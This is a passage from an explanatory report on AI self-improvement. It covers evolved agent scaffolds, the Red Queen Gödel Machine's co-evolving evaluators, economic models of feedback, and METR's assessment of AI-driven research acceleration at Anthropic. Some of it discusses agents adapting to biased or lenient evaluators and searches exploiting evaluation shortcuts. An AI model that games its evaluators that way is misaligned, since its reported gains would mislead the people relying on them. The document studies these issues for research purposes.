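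Each of these scaffolds adapted to a single game, so the results don't show that the changes would help in other games. The room for improvement may also be temporary. Wang, Zhu and colleagues started from a simplified version of a scaffold called VISTA, whose developers report perfect scores on all 25 games with the newer Claude Opus 5.

### Changes that get in each other's way

Useful changes can add up to less than the sum of their separate gains because they use the same limited time. Suppose an agent has 30 steps for each task, and three changes each make it spend 4 steps checking its work. The first check catches most of the errors. The other two find almost nothing, and the three checks leave only 18 steps for the task itself.

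*Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) reports this pattern on Terminal-Bench 2. The separate gains from adding the evolved memory, tools and middleware (code that controls how the agent runs) to the initial agent add up to 11.1 points. The full system, which also includes a new system prompt, gained only 7.3. The paper attributes the shortfall to redundant checking, but the prompt may explain part of it, since it lowered the score when added alone.

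Each new instruction also makes the prompt longer, and each new tool gives the agent another chance to choose badly, as GPT-5 did when it had to pick from a shared pool of tools. Changes can conflict directly, for example if one tool starts saving results in a new format and another still expects the old one. ELITE, the system from Ren and colleagues, checks for such conflicts when it combines changes.

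Removing parts that no longer help should reduce interference, but it is hard to tell which parts those are, because a useful part can look useless when tested without another part it depends on. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) tested an evolved scaffold for a model with 9 billion parameters. Removing any of three control mechanisms made no clear difference. Two other parts, a ledger and a file of lessons, depended on each other. With the ledger alone, the agent did no better than the bare model, but with both, it scored 0.092 higher on held-out tasks.

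New changes can also undo earlier gains. The Darwin Gödel Machine's edits broke nearly as many tasks as they fixed, so a nearly flat average can hide many losses. *EvoHarnessBench* (2026) measures how well an agent keeps its earlier abilities when its tools, skills or available agents change. The largest losses on earlier tasks ranged from 4.0% to 34.7%, depending on which of these changed. Some methods that helped agents keep their old abilities made them worse at using new ones.

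*HarnessCompass* (2026) tries to limit interference by evolving two copies of the scaffold in each round. The system changes only code, such as tools, in one copy and only guidance, such as prompts and memory, in the other. It then adds selected edits from the lower-scoring copy to the higher-scoring one, which takes priority if both have changed the same file. Because the system compares the copies by score, noise and evaluation shortcuts can still lead it to choose the wrong copy.

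### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

Most searches use the same evaluator from start to finish, so any flaw in it affects every round. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, describe a system that improves its evaluators during the search. It chooses parents in the same way as the Huxley-Gödel Machine, but each version contains both task agents and evaluators. For example, one program writes papers and another reviews them. The search works in phases called epochs:

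1. During an epoch, one evaluator judges all the task agents and doesn't change.
2. Meanwhile, the search creates new evaluators and tests them on trusted examples, such as papers with known acceptance decisions or proofs graded by people.
3. At the end of the epoch, a new evaluator takes over only if a cautious estimate of its accuracy on those examples is higher. In a tie, the old one stays.
4. After a replacement, the system discards every score that depended on the old evaluator but keeps the agents. It scores them again only when the search returns to them.

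Keeping old scores after replacing an evaluator would mislead the search. Suppose a lenient reviewer accepted 60% of one writer's papers, and a stricter reviewer now accepts 45% of a better writer's. If the search kept the old score, it would rank the worse writer higher. When Iacob and colleagues replaced evaluators without discarding scores, the ranking of the agents hardly changed.

The epochs get longer so that the cost of scoring agents again stays manageable. If the total number of evaluations doubles between checkpoints, then even redoing every old score at each one costs at most

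$$B + \frac{B}{2} + \frac{B}{4} + \dots = 2B$$

evaluations in a search with a budget of $B$.

#### Results

The researchers compared this system with a search whose evaluators stayed fixed. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, automatic tests already check the code, so an evolved code reviewer provided a second signal. Both searches used GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort to solve the tasks. The table shows results on held-out tasks.

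| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Fixed evaluators | Red Queen Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 68.8% | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Medium | 76.8% | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| High | 83.0% | 82.1% | 85.7% |

With a very strong model, the evolved scaffold beat the standard one by 13.3 points at low effort but only 2.7 at high effort, so longer reasoning seems to have replaced much of what the scaffold added. The lead over the search with fixed evaluators may also be only one or two tasks, because the evolved agents' scores are all multiples of 1/28, which would fit a test set of 28 tasks.

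No automatic test can score a research paper. On average, four AI reviewers accepted 38.8% of the papers from a writer that the Red Queen search evolved together with its reviewer, compared with 21.8% from a writer evolved with a fixed reviewer at a similar search cost. But the four reviewers' acceptance rates for the co-evolved writer's papers ranged from 2% to 81%. One of the four came from the Red Queen search, and no people judged the papers.

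The results for mathematical proofs were less clear. The best co-evolved proof writer averaged 4.33 points out of 7, against 3.73 for the one evolved with a fixed grader and 4.07 for a human-designed system. The standard errors were about 0.4, and the co-evolved system used four times as many search tokens as the fixed-grader system. When the search's own grader was left off the panel, the co-evolved system was level with the human-designed one.

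The evaluators improved more clearly. The new proof grader was more accurate than the best one from the fixed search, and finding it cost a third as much. The fixed search's paper reviewer accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. To correct this bias, the Red Queen system collected AI-written papers that an outgoing reviewer had accepted and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates. However, this method assumes that every collected paper deserved rejection, and the new reviewer was less accurate on the trusted examples than the more lenient one.

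#### What still depends on the trusted examples

*The Red Queen hypothesis*, the University of Cambridge's announcement of the work, describes it as preliminary. In the announcement, Iacob says that a self-improving agent "can only get as good as the test that scores it". The evaluators are limited in the same way by their trusted examples. If the labels are biased, the search can promote an evaluator that shares the bias, and the agents will then adapt to it. A reviewer's agreement with past decisions on human-written papers is also weak evidence of how well it will judge papers unlike any in the set.

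Choosing the best of several evaluators by their scores on the same examples is another case of selection on noisy scores. If each estimate is within $\eta$ of the evaluator's true accuracy on the examples, a replacement can be up to $2\eta$ worse than the evaluator it replaces, because one estimate may be too high and the other too low. For example, if estimates are accurate to within 3 points, the replacement can be up to 6 points worse.

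The examples can show that a reviewer or grader has improved, but they don't directly measure the quality of the papers or proofs the agents write. When the evaluator changes, an agent's acceptance rate may fall because the agent got worse or because the standard got stricter. To compare agents from different epochs, researchers have to test them all with the same outside judges, which in these experiments were also language models.

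## When would gains speed up rather than level off?

Suppose each round of self-improvement gains $f$ times as much as the round before. If the first round adds 10 points, the total after $n$ rounds is

$$10\left(1 + f + f^2 + \dots + f^{n-1}\right).$$

With $f = 0.8$, the rounds add 10, 8, 6.4 and so on, and the total approaches $10/(1 - 0.8) = 50$ but never passes it. With $f = 1$, every round adds 10, so the total grows steadily. With $f = 1.1$, the rounds add 10, 11, 12.1 and so on, and the total reaches 159 after ten rounds and 573 after twenty.

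At 0.8, every gain after the first depends on an earlier one, but the system still levels off. A better improver doesn't guarantee acceleration either. In *Hyperagents*, the transferred improvers started faster but finished at about the same level.

AI companies also get help from outside the loop, because they keep hiring researchers and buying chips. Suppose this outside help adds 10 points every round, and feedback adds $f$ times the previous round's gain. The table shows the total gain in each round.

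| Feedback factor | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 15 | 17.5 | 19.4 | 20.0 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 18 | 24.4 | 33.6 | 44.6 |
| 1.1 | 10 | 21 | 33.1 | 61.1 | 159.4 |

If $f$ is below 1, the gain per round rises and then levels off at $10/(1-f)$. With $f = 0.5$, feedback eventually doubles the rate of progress. A company can therefore speed up a lot even if its feedback is too weak to keep it accelerating.

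How quickly gains speed up also depends on how long each round takes. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes the delay between an improvement in capability and the faster research it produces. With $f = 1.1$ and no outside help, the gain per round doubles about every seven rounds, which is about seven months if a round takes a month and seven years if it takes a year.

### The economists' version

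Economists describe research with an idea production function, which relates the flow of new ideas to the effort people put in and the stock of ideas they already have. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply a version from 1995 by the economist Charles Jones. It can take the form

$$\dot{A} = L^{\lambda} A^{\phi},$$

where $L$ is research effort and $A$ is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a model of a given ability takes half as much computation to train. $\dot{A}$ is the rate at which efficiency improves. The exponent $\lambda$ describes how much extra effort helps, and $\phi$ describes how past ideas affect the search for new ones.

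If effort stays constant, each doubling of efficiency takes $2^{1-\phi}$ times as long as the one before. Suppose the first takes a year. With $\phi = 0.5$, the next three take about 1.4, 2 and 2.8 years, so progress slows but never reaches a ceiling. With $\phi = 1$, every doubling takes a year. With $\phi = 1.5$, the next three take about 0.71, 0.5 and 0.35 years, and infinitely many doublings would fit into about 3.4 years. Cunningham and colleagues call this last case, in which capabilities become infinite in a finite time, an "intelligence explosion". No real system can do that, so $\phi$ would have to fall at some point.

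Economists have found values well below 1 in traditional industries from farming to semiconductors. Ideas there get harder to find, and steady progress takes more and more research.

AI adds a second loop, in which better algorithms produce a more capable model and that model helps researchers find better algorithms. The loop's strength is the product of two elasticities, each of which is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. If a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by 0.5%, and a 1% gain in capability raises the rate of algorithmic improvement by 0.8%, the loop's strength is $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$.

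Progress accelerates without any growth in staff or computing power if $\phi$ and the strength of this loop add up to more than 1. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration. With $\phi = 0.4$, the sum in the example is 0.8, so progress slows. The same condition can be written with a feedback factor:

$$f = \frac{\text{strength of the AI loop}}{1 - \phi} > 1.$$

Here $f$ is $0.4/0.6$, or 0.67, so a 1% gain in efficiency eventually leads to a further gain of 0.67%. If a new capability made models more useful in research and raised the second elasticity from 0.8 to 1.4, $f$ would rise to $0.7/0.6$, or 1.17.

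This is the condition missing from Good's argument for an intelligence explosion.

### What raises and lowers the feedback factor

The factor can change. Models can become more useful in research, and they can also reach steps where they don't help.

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours: 60 for writing code and 40 for choosing experiments and interpreting results. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project takes 46 hours and researchers work 2.2 times as fast. Even instant coding would raise that only to 2.5 times, because the other 40 hours remain.

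A tool that halves those 40 hours would then be an enabling capability. Without faster coding, it would cut the project from 100 hours to 80, making research 1.25 times as fast. With faster coding, it would cut the project from 46 hours to 26, making research nearly 1.8 times as fast. Automating a neglected step can therefore raise $f$ more than speeding up a step that is already fast.

A shortage of computing power can also hold research back. An agent that proposes ten times as many experiments doesn't produce ten times as many results if the company can run only as many as before. The agent has to choose better experiments or learn from smaller ones. Cunningham and colleagues note that an attempt to measure how far researchers can make up for a lack of computing power was inconclusive, so nobody knows how much this shortage limits research.

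AlphaEvolve illustrates another limit. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that the system had sped up a matrix-multiplication routine used in training Gemini, the family of models AlphaEvolve runs on, by 23%. This cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Going by the company's own figures, the routine took up only about 5% of training time, so even an instant version would have saved no more than that.

The published 1% saving shows that the loop exists, but it covers only the first step, and $f$ depends on what happened next. For $f$ to reach 1, the more efficient training would have to help produce a further 1% gain that the system wouldn't otherwise have found.

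Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to cause growth spurts, in which feedback is strong for a while and then weakens. Suppose two parts of training each use half the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that part ten times more efficient makes training 1.8 times more efficient overall, but however much that part improves, training can't become more than twice as efficient. Progress then stalls until AI can improve the other part.

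*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares today's research agents to a robot that picks the low-hanging fruit. If agents can make only the easier improvements, running more of them will produce those improvements sooner but won't produce the harder ones. Those would require a better agent or an enabling capability that, like a ladder, brings them within reach.

### How strong is the feedback now?

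Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index raised AI research productivity by at least 15%. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the figure has been around 9% since coding agents arrived. They conclude that feedback is "not currently strong enough", though it seems to be getting stronger.

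In terms of the simple model, $f$ is roughly $9/15$, or 0.6, so feedback would have to be about 1.7 times as strong to sustain itself. Both percentages are uncertain. The calculation needs the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Estimates of the first range from about 3× a year for the initial stage of training to 10× for the whole process. If research effort triples every year, the return is

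$$\frac{\ln 3}{\ln 3} = 1 \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{\ln 10}{\ln 3} \approx 2.1.$$

If nothing else in the calculation changed, choosing the higher figure would double $f$, which could move it from 0.6 to above 1.

The estimate also leaves out the economic loop, in which better models earn money that pays for more chips and data. This loop is slower, but including it would make acceleration easier to sustain. Two of the researchers, who work at METR, called the calibration "very loose" in a July note (METR, 2026) and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

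#### Naam's estimate

The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In a 2026 guest essay on the blog of the economics writer Noah Smith, he estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If he measures strength in the same way, $f$ is between 0.1 and 0.2. Feedback would then make progress only 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast as without it.

Naam points out that AI systems complete little research alone. According to OpenAI's internal data, its models finished, without help, 86% of research tasks that would have taken a person less than 15 minutes. The longest tasks on which they succeeded 80% of the time took people about 15 minutes, and that length hardly changed in the first seven months of 2026. Naam would have expected it to be about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, 16 times as long, based on benchmark scores.

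Small failure rates matter in a long project. Suppose a four-hour project consists of 16 tasks, each with an 86% chance of success. An agent that can't notice and fix its own mistakes would complete all 16 tasks only 9% of the time.

This is good evidence that full automation was still some way off, but weaker evidence about $f$, because a model that needs a person's help every 15 minutes can still make that person much faster. The trend may also be flat partly because researchers give models harder work as the models improve, which could keep the success rate the same even though the models are doing more. Naam acknowledges that OpenAI's tasks differ from those in the benchmarks.

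Smith says in his introduction to the essay that he is agnostic, because the argument depends on many assumptions. He also doubts the answer matters much in practice. He argues that if AI is already improving so quickly, it will be far beyond human ability by 2040 with or without an explosion.

### What Anthropic has reported

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of the work under human supervision. The figure is self-reported, and it depends partly on the systems it describes because Anthropic used its own models to rate the tasks.

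Naam reports that Claude collaborated on or led over 90% of the tasks in Anthropic's data, but completed none autonomously. The share of tasks Claude works on also doesn't directly measure how much faster research gets. If the 26% of tasks that Claude led were mostly easy and used to take up 10% of researchers' time, handing them over completely would make research only 1.1 times as fast.

Code output has the same problem. Anthropic says its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, calculates that this would make each researcher more than twice as productive if the new code is as good and concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree with the assumptions and conclusion.

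Anthropic's staff estimate a much larger speedup from AI than outsiders do. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* put the speedup at about 1.55 times, a low-confidence guess far below the 4 times in its title. By October, staff using the newest internal model estimated in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

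METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because one person's speed-up doesn't carry over to the whole company. METR had made a similar criticism in May of a survey in Anthropic's February risk report. Even if the answers were accurate, researchers who work 12 times as fast may still have to wait for the same experiments to finish.

#### The twofold threshold

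Anthropic treats a doubling of the pace of progress as a warning sign for the risks of automated research. In its public August risk report, the company said that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the company was less certain in the private version, where it gave a central estimate of just under two and called an overall speed-up of more than two plausible.

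In September, Anthropic still hadn't found a sustained twofold acceleration. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

METR later agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also said that Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration.

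### METR's November assessment

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data on benchmark scores, training, computing power, headcount and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

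METR concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, and METR says it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an earlier figure of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released.

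The confidence interval covers only part of the uncertainty. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Anthropic's progress may have looked unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make the later rise look steeper. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warns the speed-up may not extend to messy tasks that are hard to grade.

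Rising scores don't show what caused the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause it, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. METR considers this share very uncertain, and thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Most of AI's contribution came from assisting people, though there were some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

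METR found no sign that algorithms, data or computing power would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But it isn't confident about this, because its view of these possible bottlenecks changed several times as more evidence came in.

#### The missing evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove details that could help other developers go faster. METR could publish its overall conclusions and say which relied on redacted evidence, but readers can't check the reasoning. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not settle the question.

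Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions and promised that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks.

Other companies have disclosed less. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, found no systematic reporting on how much research AI companies have automated or how much of their progress comes from AI-generated ideas. We therefore can't infer from METR's result how fast the rest of the industry is accelerating.

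#### Checkable tasks and open-ended research

Salvaggio (2026) argues in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that METR's findings rest too heavily on tests whose answers can be checked automatically. Companies train models on this kind of task, so progress on it may not carry over to deciding what to study.

He cites an experiment in which Kirgis and colleagues gave agents questions from unpublished research papers and asked the original researchers to judge the results. The agents could do the engineering, but they didn't recognise when an approach had failed and they needed to start again. An unautomated step like this can hold $f$ down, although the experiment covered only two papers and used models older than Anthropic's latest internal ones.

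Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish between narrow and broad capabilities. Feedback depends only on the abilities that help improve AI, and many of those involve work that can be checked, such as making code run faster. AI research could therefore accelerate for a while even if progress in most other kinds of work didn't. Salvaggio's objection is strongest against the claim that all of AI is advancing twice as fast, but METR doesn't claim that.

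### What a doubling implies

METR's finding is compatible with the estimate that feedback is too weak to sustain itself. Anthropic's staff and computing power were growing throughout the period, and feedback with $f = 0.5$ is enough to double the rate of progress when outside help continues.

We can put the estimates on the same scale by assuming that outside help grows at a constant rate and that progress has settled at its new pace. If AI makes progress $s$ times as fast, then $f = 1 - 1/s$. If AI caused 80% of a twofold acceleration, $s$ is 1.8.

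| Source | Estimate | Implied feedback factor |
|---|---|---|
| Naam | Feedback must be 5 to 10 times stronger | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 9% per index point, with 15% needed | About 0.6 |
| METR, central estimate | 2 times as fast, 80% of the rise from AI | About 0.44 |
| METR, wider range | 1.3 to 3 times as fast, 80% of the rise from AI | 0.2 to 0.6 |

If METR's central estimate is right, Naam's is probably too low. He could still be right if AI caused much less than 80% of the acceleration, or if the true speed-up is near the bottom of METR's range.

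However, progress may not have settled. Coding agents became much more useful during 2026, so their full effect on later models may not have appeared yet. In the earlier table, the system with $f = 1.1$ also exceeds double its original rate in the second round, and then keeps accelerating. A single comparison of progress before and after October 2025 can't distinguish that system from one that is about to level off at double the old rate.

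A third measurement in late 2027 would help, provided Anthropic's staff and computing power keep growing as they have. If its models are still improving at about twice the old rate, $f$ is probably near 0.5. If they are improving at four times the old rate, feedback has become much stronger, but the rate could still level off there if $f$ is 0.75.
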